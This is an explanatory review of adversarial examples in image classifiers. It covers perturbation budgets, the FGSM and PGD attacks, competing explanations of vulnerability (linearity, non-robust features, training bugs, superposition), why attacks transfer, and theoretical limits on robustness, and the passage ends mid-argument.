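# Adversarial examples: why classifiers remain vulnerable and why robustness differs between data points

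## What is an adversarial example, and how is robustness measured?

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has deliberately made a small change so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although its correct label has not changed. In the usual illustration, repeated in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a model correctly labels a picture of a panda, but names a different animal after someone adjusts the picture by amounts too small for a person to notice. The effect also occurs outside still images. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes changes to sound that nobody can hear through a loudspeaker, and changes that make an object detector draw its boxes in the wrong place. Image classifiers remain the standard test bed, partly because anyone can compare two pictures and check that the label should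 have stayed the same.

For the same model and attack, some images get a different predicted label after a tiny change, while others keep theirs after a much larger one. The single percentage that researchers usually report hides this difference.

### Scores, margins and boundaries

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, with one brightness value for each pixel of a grey image and three (red, green and blue) for each pixel of a colour image. Researchers usually scale these values to between 0 and 1. Ordinary image files allow 256 levels for each value, so the smallest step on this scale is 1/255.

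The classifier uses this list to compute a score for every label, and it returns the label with the highest score. The scores also depend on a large set of internal numbers called weights. During training, a program gives the classifier labelled examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that is large when the correct label gets a low score. The margin is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label. If "cat" scores 3.1 and the runner-up "dog" scores 2.4 on a picture of a cat, the margin is 0.7. A negative margin means that the classifier is wrong.

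Every possible picture can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each label, and the decision boundary is the surface where the two top scores tie. The scores change smoothly as the pixel values change, but the label changes abruptly at the boundary. A picture's boundary distance is the size of the smallest change that alters the model's decision.

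The margin is a difference between scores, which can be computed after running the model once. The boundary distance is how much a picture must change to reach the boundary, and finding it requires a search. A picture with a large margin may still be close to the boundary if the scores change steeply around it.

### The discovery in 2013

Two groups discovered adversarial examples independently. The first worked in computer security, where spammers had long evaded filters by misspelling suspicious words and inserting innocent ones. Earlier research on such evasion covered only linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, and a few similarly simple kinds. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) extended it to neural networks and non-linear support vector machines (a family of classifiers then in wide use) in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared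 in 2013. They treated evasion as the optimisation problem of finding the input with the lowest "malicious" score within a set distance of the original. They searched for this input by following the gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest.

Their main test used a malicious-PDF detector that counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred. Removing an object from a PDF tends to break the file, but adding one is easy, so they allowed the attacker only to raise the counts. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine. An attacker who didn't have the detector, and had only 100 sample files to train a substitute, did nearly as well.

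Neural networks at first seemed much harder to evade in this experiment because their score was almost flat around many malicious files, which left the attack with no slope to follow. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards known harmless files, the attack worked. An attack may therefore fail because its search was poor, not because the classifier is robust, and researchers have faced this difficulty ever since.

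In December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the effect in deep image networks and gave adversarial examples their name, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They chose a wrong label for each picture and searched for the smallest change that would make the network assign it. They succeeded with every picture and network they tried. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a 2012 network for photographs, labelled a whole set of altered pictures "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

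Two controls made the finding hard to dismiss. The first added random noise to handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the images barely readable, yet the network still classified 51% of them correctly, while deliberate changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to 0%. The second control tested transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another. Szegedy and colleagues split the training digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Examples made for a network trained on the first half fooled a network trained on the second only 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. Enlarging the changes to a standard deviation of 0.1 raised the rate to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. The two networks had therefore learned some of the same weaknesses from different data.

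### Saying what the attacker may do

A claim that a classifier is robust is meaningful only with a stated threat model, which specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the model. An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can therefore compute gradients. An attacker with black-box access does not have the weights, and either sends the model inputs and observes its outputs or builds a substitute model and relies on adversarial examples transferring from it to the target. Researchers mostly test in the white-box setting, since a defence that depends on secrecy fails once an attacker learns the secret.

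The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make. Its meaning depends on the norm, which is the rule for measuring the size of a change. Each picture in CIFAR-10, the most common dataset in this research, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. The ℓ∞ norm of a change is the largest change to any one of those values. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the whole change, calculated as the square root of the sum of all 3,072 squared differences.

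Budgets in different norms cannot be compared by their numbers. Suppose an attacker moves each of an image's 3,072 values by 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. This change has an ℓ∞ size of 8/255, or 0.031, and an ℓ2 size of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.74, the attacker could instead switch three values from fully dark to fully bright and leave the rest alone, which the ℓ∞ budget would forbid. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is numerically about sixteen times as large as an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, but an attacker who spreads it evenly can move each value by only about 2.3/255.

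Three datasets recur in what follows:

- CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes as 60,000 small colour pictures in 10 classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing.
- CIFAR-100, with pictures of the same size in 100 classes; *CIFAR 100* lists 500 training and 100 test pictures for each class.
- ImageNet, whose standard version has stayed the same since 2012, with 1,281,167 training and 50,000 validation photographs by ImageNet's own count. The photographs come from Flickr and other search engines, and ImageNet (2012) gives the number of object categories as 1,000.

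For CIFAR-10, the customary ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, with 2/255 and 4/255 as milder variants. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, knew of no published reason for these exact values. They reported that among 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the closest two with different labels were 0.27 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, nearly nine times the customary budget. An attacker who stays within 8/255 therefore cannot turn one of these pictures into another with a different label. This supports the assumption that the attack leaves the correct label unchanged, but does not prove it for every picture.

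### From boundary distance to robust accuracy

For a linear classifier, the boundary distance has an exact formula. Suppose a model labels pictures "cat" or "dog" using a single score, which is a weighted sum of the 3,072 pixel values plus a constant. Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a positive score means "cat". The score represents the cat score minus the dog score, so on a picture of a cat it is the margin.

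An attacker who may move each value by ε does the most damage by lowering every value that has a positive weight and raising every value that has a negative one. Each of the 3,072 moves takes 0.01 × ε off the score, and together they take off 30.72 × ε. The picture reaches the boundary when this loss equals the score it started with:

ℓ∞ boundary distance = score ÷ sum of absolute weights = score ÷ 30.72

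A cat picture with a score of 0.5 has a boundary distance of 0.016, about 4/255. One with a score of 2 has a boundary distance of 0.065, about 17/255. At ε = 8/255, the attacker can lower either score by 0.96, which changes the first picture's label to "dog" with a score of −0.46 but leaves the second a "cat" with a score of 1.04. This calculation ignores the requirement that values stay between 0 and 1, which can only make the attack harder. Random noise has much less effect because, if each value moves up or down by 8/255 with equal probability, most of the effects cancel and the score typically shifts by about 0.017.

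Risse and colleagues prove the general rule that the norm of the attack determines which norm of the weights to divide by. For ℓ2 attacks, the divisor is the Euclidean length of the weights, here 0.554, and the two distances become 0.90 and 3.6. The second picture is still four times as far from the boundary as the first, because changing the norm for a linear classifier rescales every distance by the same factor. In deep networks, which of two pictures is farther from the boundary can depend on the norm.

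Accuracy figures come from counting such pictures. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy at ε is the share for which every change within the budget leaves the classification correct, which amounts to this:

robust accuracy at ε = share of test inputs that the model gets right and whose boundary distance exceeds ε

At ε = 0 it equals clean accuracy. If a test set consisted of the two cat pictures above, robust accuracy would be 100% at 2/255, 50% at 8/255 and 0% at 20/255. The model would be the same throughout. Robust accuracy therefore reduces a whole spread of distances to one count, and the count treats a picture that falls at 1/255 exactly like one that falls at 7/255. (Boundary distance is itself only one measure of robustness at a single point; another is the chance that random noise changes the decision.)

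The choice of ε can even decide which model looks better. Risse and colleagues attacked several small CIFAR-10 networks at three ℓ∞ budgets. Converted from error rates into robust accuracy, their results for three training methods were:

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training (on attacked examples) | 62% | 32% | 8% |
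| Training on a provable worst-case bound | 57% | 43% | 27% |

Adversarial training performs best at a budget of 1/255 but is clearly beaten at the two larger budgets. Rankings can reverse for other classifiers too. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two non-overlapping finite sets of budgets, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier is better at every budget in the first set and worse at every budget in the second. Yet 12 of the 22 robustness papers they surveyed from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported results for only one budget.

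### How an attack searches

In a deep network, the scores are nonlinear functions of the input, and no formula gives the distance to the decision boundary. An attacker can still compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which measures how the loss would respond to a tiny change in each pixel value. Backpropagation, the procedure used to compute gradients for training, also computes this gradient and takes about the same amount of computation.

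Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, built the simplest attack from this, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Near the original picture x, with correct label y, the loss L behaves almost like a weighted sum whose weights are given by the gradient. As in the linear example, FGSM therefore moves every value by the full ε, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.

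x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

The symbol ∇ₓ L stands for the gradient, and "sign" keeps only whether each of its values is positive or negative. On a linear model, this is the worst possible change. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the method at ε = 0.25 to a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. On a deep network, the method only approximates the worst change, but that is often enough to cause an error. They showed a successful attack on a large ImageNet network with ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest brightness step an ordinary image file can record.

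The weakness of a single large step is that the gradient at the starting point may point the wrong way a little further on. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and looks again after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard tool. For an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original picture.
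2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Put back any value that has strayed outside the budget. If a value began at 100/255 and has reached 110/255, a budget of 8/255 returns it to 108/255.
5. Repeat from the second step for a fixed number of rounds.

In symbols, with xₜ for the picture after t rounds and Π for the return to within the budget (the "projection"):

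xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

PGD was a stronger attack than FGSM on a CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack. The network classified 87.3% of clean test pictures correctly. At ε = 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps of 2/255, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. All three tests used the same network, so its true robust accuracy at this ε was at most 45.8%. Attacks were weaker when they were computed without access to the network itself. When Mądry and colleagues ran the 7-step attack on a separately trained copy and transferred the results, accuracy was 64.2%. It was 86.0% when the copy had ordinary training.

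The true robust accuracy could be lower than 45.8%, but it is hard to say by how much. For a handful of pictures, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that such attacks could miss isolated points with higher loss. Researchers now put less trust in any single attack and usually test with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

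Every successful attack gives an upper limit on a picture's boundary distance, because the boundary is no further away than the altered picture. A failed attack gives no limit, so establishing a lower limit takes a proof, or certificate, that no change below some size can alter the decision. Brau and colleagues explain that, for common deep networks, deciding exactly in every case whether a harmful change exists within the budget is NP-complete, which means that the computing time of every known method can become impractically long as the network grows. For most pictures and most large models, we therefore know only an upper limit on the boundary distance.

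## Why do trained classifiers have adversarial examples?

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) trained a network in the ordinary way. The network classified 94.1% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly, but only 0.7% under attack at 8/255, which changes the pictures only slightly. Different researchers have attributed this vulnerability to the way networks add up their inputs, the patterns they pick up from data, accidents of a particular training run, or the way networks store many patterns in a limited space.

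### Many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in 2014 that the main cause of adversarial examples is linearity. Deep networks are nonlinear overall, but they respond almost linearly to small changes to the input. The most common kind of unit, the ReLU, passes on positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as no unit switches between these two cases, a network of ReLUs computes each score as a weighted sum of the pixel values.

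In the linear cat-or-dog model from the previous section, the worst change at 8/255 moved the score by about 0.96, and a random change of the same size by only about 0.017. This gap widens as the number of pixel values, d, grows, because the sum of d random signs is typically only about √d. For weights of equal size w, the comparison is:

worst change ÷ typical random change = (d · w · ε) ÷ (√d · w · ε) = √d

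The ratio here is √3,072, or about 55. For a common ImageNet input, with 224 × 224 pixels and three colours, it would be about 388, though unequal weights make the ratio smaller. Linearity therefore explains why a classifier can withstand random noise but fail under a deliberate change of the same size.

However, the ratio compares one change with another, not with the margin. The cat picture with a score of 2 survives the worst change at 8/255, and a linear model whose pictures all had such scores would be robust. Shi and Ding (2019), in *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification*, worked out when this happens for two classes whose examples scatter around two centres with Gaussian noise. If each centre lies a distance m from the best linear boundary, and the noise has standard deviation σ in every direction, their formulas give, for ℓ2 attacks:

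clean accuracy = Φ(m/σ)

robust accuracy = Φ((m − ε)/σ)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z standard deviations. With σ = 1, m = 4 and ε = 5.7, clean accuracy is 99.997% but robust accuracy is 4.5%. Raising robust accuracy to about 98% would require m = 7.7. The problem gets worse in high dimensions, because an ℓ2 budget that allows the same small change to every pixel grows with √d, while the separation needed for high clean accuracy stays the same.

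Shi and Ding use 19 × 19 grids in which only the centre cell differs systematically between the classes. An attacker who puts the entire allowed change into that cell also changes the picture's meaning for a person, so the result is hardly an adversarial example. They therefore set a separate limit, here 1.2, on changes along the direction that truly separates the classes. A classifier that used only the centre cell would then keep a robust accuracy of 99.7%. But a support vector machine trained on samples also gives some weight to the 360 irrelevant cells, and many small changes to those cells can add up to an error. Linearity amplifies the effect of these weights but doesn't determine which cells receive them.

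### Patterns that predict the label but don't survive an attack

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), argued that networks are fragile partly because they respond to real patterns in the data that people don't notice. Crawford and colleagues restate their definitions. A feature is a function φ that takes a picture and returns a number for each label, which measures how strongly some signal in the picture points to that label. Write φ_y(x) for the number it gives to the correct label y. Then, for positive thresholds ρ and γ:

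φ is useful if the average of φ_y(x) over the data is at least ρ

φ is robustly useful if the average of the lowest value of φ_y(x + δ), over all changes δ within the budget, is at least γ

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. It predicts the label on ordinary data, and a small perturbation can reverse it.

An invented example shows how such a feature could arise. Suppose that in cat pictures a faint texture makes half of the 3,072 values 0.01 brighter than average and the other half 0.01 darker, and that dog pictures have the opposite texture. People wouldn't see the texture, but a classifier can detect it by averaging all the deviations, with the sign reversed for the half that is darker in cats. The texture then contributes +0.01 to the average for cats and −0.01 for dogs. Suppose also that the rest of the picture makes each value vary independently by about 0.2. The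 average then varies by only 0.2 ÷ √3,072, or 0.0036, so the texture alone would identify 99.7% of the pictures. But an attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can shift the average by 0.031, which turns +0.01 into −0.021 and makes a cat look like a dog to this classifier. Real pixel values aren't independent, so the numbers would differ in practice, but the attacker can still reverse the weak signal because the classifier detects it by adding up many small deviations.

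On this view, training has worked as intended. It rewards accuracy, and the texture improves accuracy.

Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea with an experiment whose result is still surprising:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Use PGD to alter every training picture until the classifier gives it a chosen wrong label.
3. Store the altered picture with that wrong label, so that a person sees, for example, a dog labelled "cat".
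4. Train a new classifier from scratch on only these pictures, and test it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

If the alterations exploited only quirks of the first classifier, the second would learn nothing useful from them and should score no better than the 10% expected from guessing. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with random wrong labels, the new classifier scored 62.0%. In a harsher version, they gave every picture the label of the next class in the list. A classifier that relied on the visible content of these pictures would consistently learn the wrong answer and score close to zero, but theirs scored 33.4%. The alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of the target class.

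Such patterns can also cause errors without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of unaltered test images on which robust models do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard models' errors to misleading non-robust features. It also cites a 2023 argument that non-robust features are useful only to models trained on labelled examples. If that is right, their usefulness depends on the learning task as well as on the data.

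### Adversarial examples without useful features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, accepted the experiment but showed that adversarial examples don't have to work this way. He trained a target network f on CIFAR-10, and ten more networks of the same design from different random starting weights. His attack then searched for a picture x′ within the budget that made this sum small:

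L(f, x′, target label) + average over the ten networks fᵢ of L(fᵢ, x′, correct label)

The first loss is low when f gives the wrong label the attacker wants, and the second is low when the other ten networks still give the correct label. The search therefore avoids changes that would make networks in general predict the target class.

At 8/255, this attack succeeded against f 98.6% of the time, but made a newly trained network give the target label only 0.8% of the time. For ordinary PGD, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%. Nakkiran then repeated the harsher version of the training experiment with examples from both attacks. After training on ordinary PGD examples, a new classifier gave the correct label on 23.7% of normal test pictures and the next class's label on 40.4%. After training on the non-transferring examples, a new classifier gave the correct label on 2.5% and the next class's label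 on 75.9%. This second classifier had learned from the visible content of the pictures because the perturbations contained almost nothing it could learn from.

Nakkiran also built a task that has no non-robust features on any reasonable definition. The pictures are all black or all white, coded as −1 and +1, with slight pixel noise and a wrong label on 10% of them. A simple linear classifier can resist ℓ∞ attacks up to 0.9 on this scale. Yet when he trained a ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, on 10,000 samples until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip its prediction on nearly every test picture. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. His explanation is that fitting the wrong labels forced the network to make its scores change very steeply between similar pictures.

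Ilyas and colleagues responded that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features, and that fixing bugs would still leave the ones that do. That seems right, and the two sets of experiments don't conflict. Nakkiran's objection to the definition is harder to answer. He argues that for every robust feature you can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data and differs only elsewhere, so every dataset has non-robust features by definition. The concept is informative only if there is some limit on which functions count as features. But the training experiment doesn't depend on the definition and is the better evidence.

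### How common are the two kinds?

Crawford and colleagues use the term "adversarial bugs" for adversarial examples that don't rely on adding or removing features of the data, and devised a way to estimate how many there are. For each network under attack, they trained four more with the same design and procedure but different random starting weights. They averaged the label probabilities from these four and measured how far the average moved between the original picture and the attacked one, using the Jensen–Shannon distance (a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities). They then divided this by the typical distance between clean pictures from the two classes involved. A result near 1 means the attack changed the four networks' average prediction about as much as replacing the picture with one from the target class would, while a result near 0 means the attack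 exploited a weakness specific to the attacked network.

The table counts a successful attack as a bug if the result is below 0.10. Both networks are ResNet50s trained on CIFAR-10.

| Budget ε | Standard training: robust accuracy | Standard training: bugs among successful attacks | Adversarial training: robust accuracy | Adversarial training: bugs among successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
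| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 83.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

With small budgets, most successful attacks on the standard network are bugs, while at 8/255 nearly all use features. For the adversarially trained network, the same shift happens at much larger budgets. The exact shares depend on the cutoff. Lowering it from 0.10 to 0.01 reduces the first figure for bugs from 64.3% to 23.1%. The shares also cover only the attacks that PGD found. At 8/255 PGD produced almost no bugs, but Nakkiran searched for non-transferring examples on a smaller network and found them for nearly every picture at the same budget. This suggests that bugs are plentiful, but that PGD tends to find attacks that use features when the budget is large enough.

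A separate test supports the distinction. Crawford and colleagues had trained their network with augmentation, using copies of the pictures that were randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured. They applied the same random alterations to adversarial examples made at 16/255. Ordinary PGD examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Examples made with Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them went back to the original picture's label. A pattern that the network has learned to recognise in many positions should survive a small shift, but there is no reason to expect the effect of a blind spot to survive one.

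The two weaknesses also have different remedies. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a training method that seeks weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. At a perturbation size of 1/255, it reduced the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1%. But SAM left the average ℓ∞ change needed to alter the features at 0.013, while adversarial training raised it to 0.051.

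Non-robust features may cause most of the errors at larger budgets, but an attempt to remove them from the training data did not make an ordinarily trained network robust at those budgets. Ilyas and colleagues first tried this with a "robust dataset", which Crawford and colleagues rebuilt. They altered each training picture until an adversarially trained network's internal representation of it was close to that of a target picture, then gave it the target's label. The new pictures should therefore contain mainly features that the robust network uses. A network trained on them in the ordinary way reached 84.5% clean accuracy and 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255, but only 2.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, where the adversarially trained network reached 61.6%.

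Crawford and colleagues found that bugs made up only 9.6% of the successful attacks at 8/255, though they had expected that the attacks might succeed because the dataset gives no protection against bugs. They concluded that the non-robust features had returned. When they used the new network to build another dataset in the same way, its pictures resembled those made with a standard network, with no visible trace of the target class. They made this comparison only by eye, but it fits their explanation that robust features are partly made up of non-robust ones, which ordinary training can pick out again. What a network learns depends on the training method as well as the pictures, so cleaning the data is not enough to keep it from learning non-robust features.

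### More features than dimensions

More recent work examines how a network stores its features. A layer represents an input as a list of numbers, called activations, and researchers often model each feature as a direction in the space of such lists. A space with 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other. Networks seem to need more. For example, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that ResNet18 computes scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes from 512 numbers. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition, and it forces some directions to overlap.

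Overlap causes interference. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, of length 1, then reading the strength of feature j gives:

reading of feature j = aⱼ + sum over the other features i of aᵢ × (vⱼ · vᵢ)

The product vⱼ · vᵢ is zero for directions at right angles and grows the more they overlap. Suppose that "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 60 other features. An ordinary picture might contain two of them at strength 0.5, which adds 0.1 to the reading for "cat". An attacker who activates all 60 at a barely noticeable strength of 0.05 adds 0.3. As with the pixels of the linear model, many small contributions add up because the attacker can choose them all to shift the reading in the same direction.

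*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) tested this in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then try to reconstruct them. These networks store more features when each feature is rarer in the data, so the experiments controlled superposition by varying how rare the features were. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension (correlation of about 0.99 for one type of attack), except for a dip where features settled into opposite pairs. Adversarial training also reduced the number of features per dimension, so the effect ran in both directions.

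Nobody can yet set the level of superposition directly in a real network. Gorton and Lewis instead studied ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet to different levels of robustness. They fitted sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features. The autoencoders rebuilt the more robust networks' activations more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis read as a sign of less superposition. PGD examples also activated 2.8 times as many features as clean pictures in the last group of layers. Both results fit the theory, but neither measures superposition itself. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), contrasts these results with work by Bereska and colleagues (2025), whose count of effective features sometimes rose as networks became more robust.

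Stevinson and colleagues designed a cleaner test using a synthetic task. Each input contains numerical evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the largest total, so they could recompute the correct label after any attack, which is impossible with photographs. The network had to pass everything through a layer with fewer numbers than classes. The perturbations that PGD found pointed close to the direction the interference formula predicted, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would mean identical directions, and random directions scored 0). When the layer had as many numbers as there were classes, the network stored the classes at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

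The evidence is weaker for real pictures. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers (networks that process an image as a set of patches) on CIFAR-10, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. They used the overlaps among the class directions in the final layer to predict how strongly each attack would push towards classes other than the original and the target. The correlation between the predicted and measured pushes was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two numbers for the ten classes, but only 0.16 when it had ten. But Shi and colleagues note that robustness stayed low and roughly flat as the layer's width changed. Overlap among the class directions therefore can't be the main reason why the wider networks are vulnerable, although overlap in earlier layers, which this experiment didn't measure, may still contribute. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient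 for adversarial examples, but not that it is necessary. Gorton and Lewis's suggestion that it may be the primary cause goes beyond the evidence so far.

### Why attacks transfer

Szegedy and colleagues had already found that networks trained on different halves of a dataset share some weaknesses. According to the feature account, this is because both halves contain the same non-robust features, so both networks learn them, and an attack that reverses such a feature fools both. Nakkiran's results support this explanation, since examples designed not to transfer taught a new classifier almost nothing. In their response, Ilyas and colleagues noted that his dataset fit the trend they had already found between how well examples transfer and how much a new network can learn from them.

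In a synthetic task, Stevinson and colleagues found that attacks transferred reliably between networks only when the networks stored what they had learned in a similar way, which depended on correlations in the data. The networks started from different random weights, and all learned to classify with more than 95% accuracy. When the inputs varied independently, each network arranged its class directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When some classes tended to appear in pairs, 33% transferred. When a pattern of correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks arrived at nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

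Crawford and colleagues take an attack's transfer to other networks as a sign that it has changed features of the data. By this measure, an attack that exploits interference would count as a bug in the task with independent inputs and as feature-based in the task with the ring, although the mechanism is the same. On real images it would probably tend to count as feature-based, because the CIFAR-10 transformers developed similar overlaps from different starting weights. The measure separates weaknesses that networks share from those specific to one network, but it can't show that every shared weakness comes from a pattern in the data.

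### Which accounts are compatible?

Linearity and non-robust features are compatible explanations. Linearity explains why small changes can have a large effect, and non-robust features explain which small changes do. In the invented texture example, the classifier detects the faint pattern by adding up thousands of small values, and when the attacker reverses the pattern, the small changes add up in the same sum.

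Superposition is compatible with linearity for the same reason, but its relation to non-robust features is less settled. Ilyas and colleagues treat fragility as a property of a pattern in the data. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust if the network stored it at right angles to the directions that matter for the decision, and fragile if it overlapped with them. Each account can be true of different features. A classifier that relies on the faint texture is vulnerable however the network stores it, because an attacker can reverse the texture itself. But in the synthetic task, the fragility disappeared once the network had enough room to store its features without overlap.

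Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tries to combine the two accounts. He gave a toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and called the weak ones non-robust. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly those 70, so it had fewer features to store and less superposition. The result is suggestive, but he had made the strong features 30 times as large as the weak ones, so an attack of fixed size was likely from the start to spoil the weak ones. Whether real networks do the same is untested.

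In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) give a geometric account that is compatible with all of these, because it describes what training produces more than why. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a standard CIFAR-10 network assigned it to a class with more than 90% confidence. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural pictures of a class varied in only 10 to 20. They argue that if the region of images the network confidently labels "cat" extends in almost every direction, every picture of a dog must lie close to it. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust. In their simplified model, raising the dimension of a region cut the average squared distance to it from about 500 to about 50. That is still a distance of about 7,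 four times the largest ℓ2 change possible when each pixel value can change by at most 8/255, so dimension alone doesn't explain why real attacks can be so small.

Adversarial bugs can occur without any of the other causes except steep scores. Nakkiran's black and white squares have no faint patterns to exploit and only two classes to store, but the network was still fragile because it had fitted wrong labels. One network can therefore have several weaknesses. According to Stevinson and colleagues, an attack exploits whichever needs the smallest perturbation, so removing one weakness may still leave the network vulnerable through another. After SAM removed most of the bugs from Crawford and colleagues' network, its robust accuracy at 3/255 was still only 7.5%.

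## Could any classifier avoid them?

Several theorems suggest that better design or training may not be enough to remove the weaknesses of the networks described so far. Some imply that every classifier for a certain kind of data has adversarial examples. Others imply that a robust classifier can exist, but that it would be less accurate or need more data, a larger network or more computing time. All of these theorems rest on assumptions about the data, and most of the dispute is about whether real images satisfy them.

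### In high dimensions, most points are near an error

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a task that a simple rule solves perfectly. Each point lies on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must identify which sphere. In 500 dimensions, they trained a network on 50 million random points, then tested it on 20 million more without finding an error. A PGD search restricted to the sphere did find errors. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error was 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

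Gilmer and colleagues proved that any classifier with a given error rate on the inner sphere has errors close to most points. In n dimensions:

average distance to the nearest error ≤ about Φ⁻¹(1 − error rate) ÷ √n

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Φ in the previous section, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because 99% of a normal distribution lies below 2.33 standard deviations. The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, a rule about which set of a given size has the smallest neighbourhood. Errors are farthest from everything else when they all lie in one cap around a pole. But nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator, whichever pole you choose, because each coordinate of a random point is typically about 1/√n. In 500 dimensions, a cap with 1% of the surface begins 0.10 from the equator, so the average point is about that far from an error. Doubling that distance would require reducing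 the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

Sixty trained networks of three designs came close to the largest distance that the formula allows. Only a classifier with no errors can exceed that limit. A simpler network, whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, learned a perfect solution from unlimited fresh data. When Gilmer and colleagues trained it on only a million points, it still made no errors on 20 million test points, but more than half of its 500 coefficients were outside the range that perfect accuracy requires. Training that started from a perfect solution lowered the average loss but introduced adversarial examples within 1,000 steps.

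The same geometry appears in other spaces, such as strings of n random bits. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) cites a proof that an attacker who can flip on the order of √n bits can raise the error rate from 1% to 50%.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, extended the argument to a much wider range of data. They treated pictures as points in a cube where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, and let U be the highest density of that class's pictures, where 1 means an even spread over the whole cube. For ℓ2 attacks they proved:

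share of the class that is misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε ≥ 1 − U × e^(−2πε²) ÷ (2πε)

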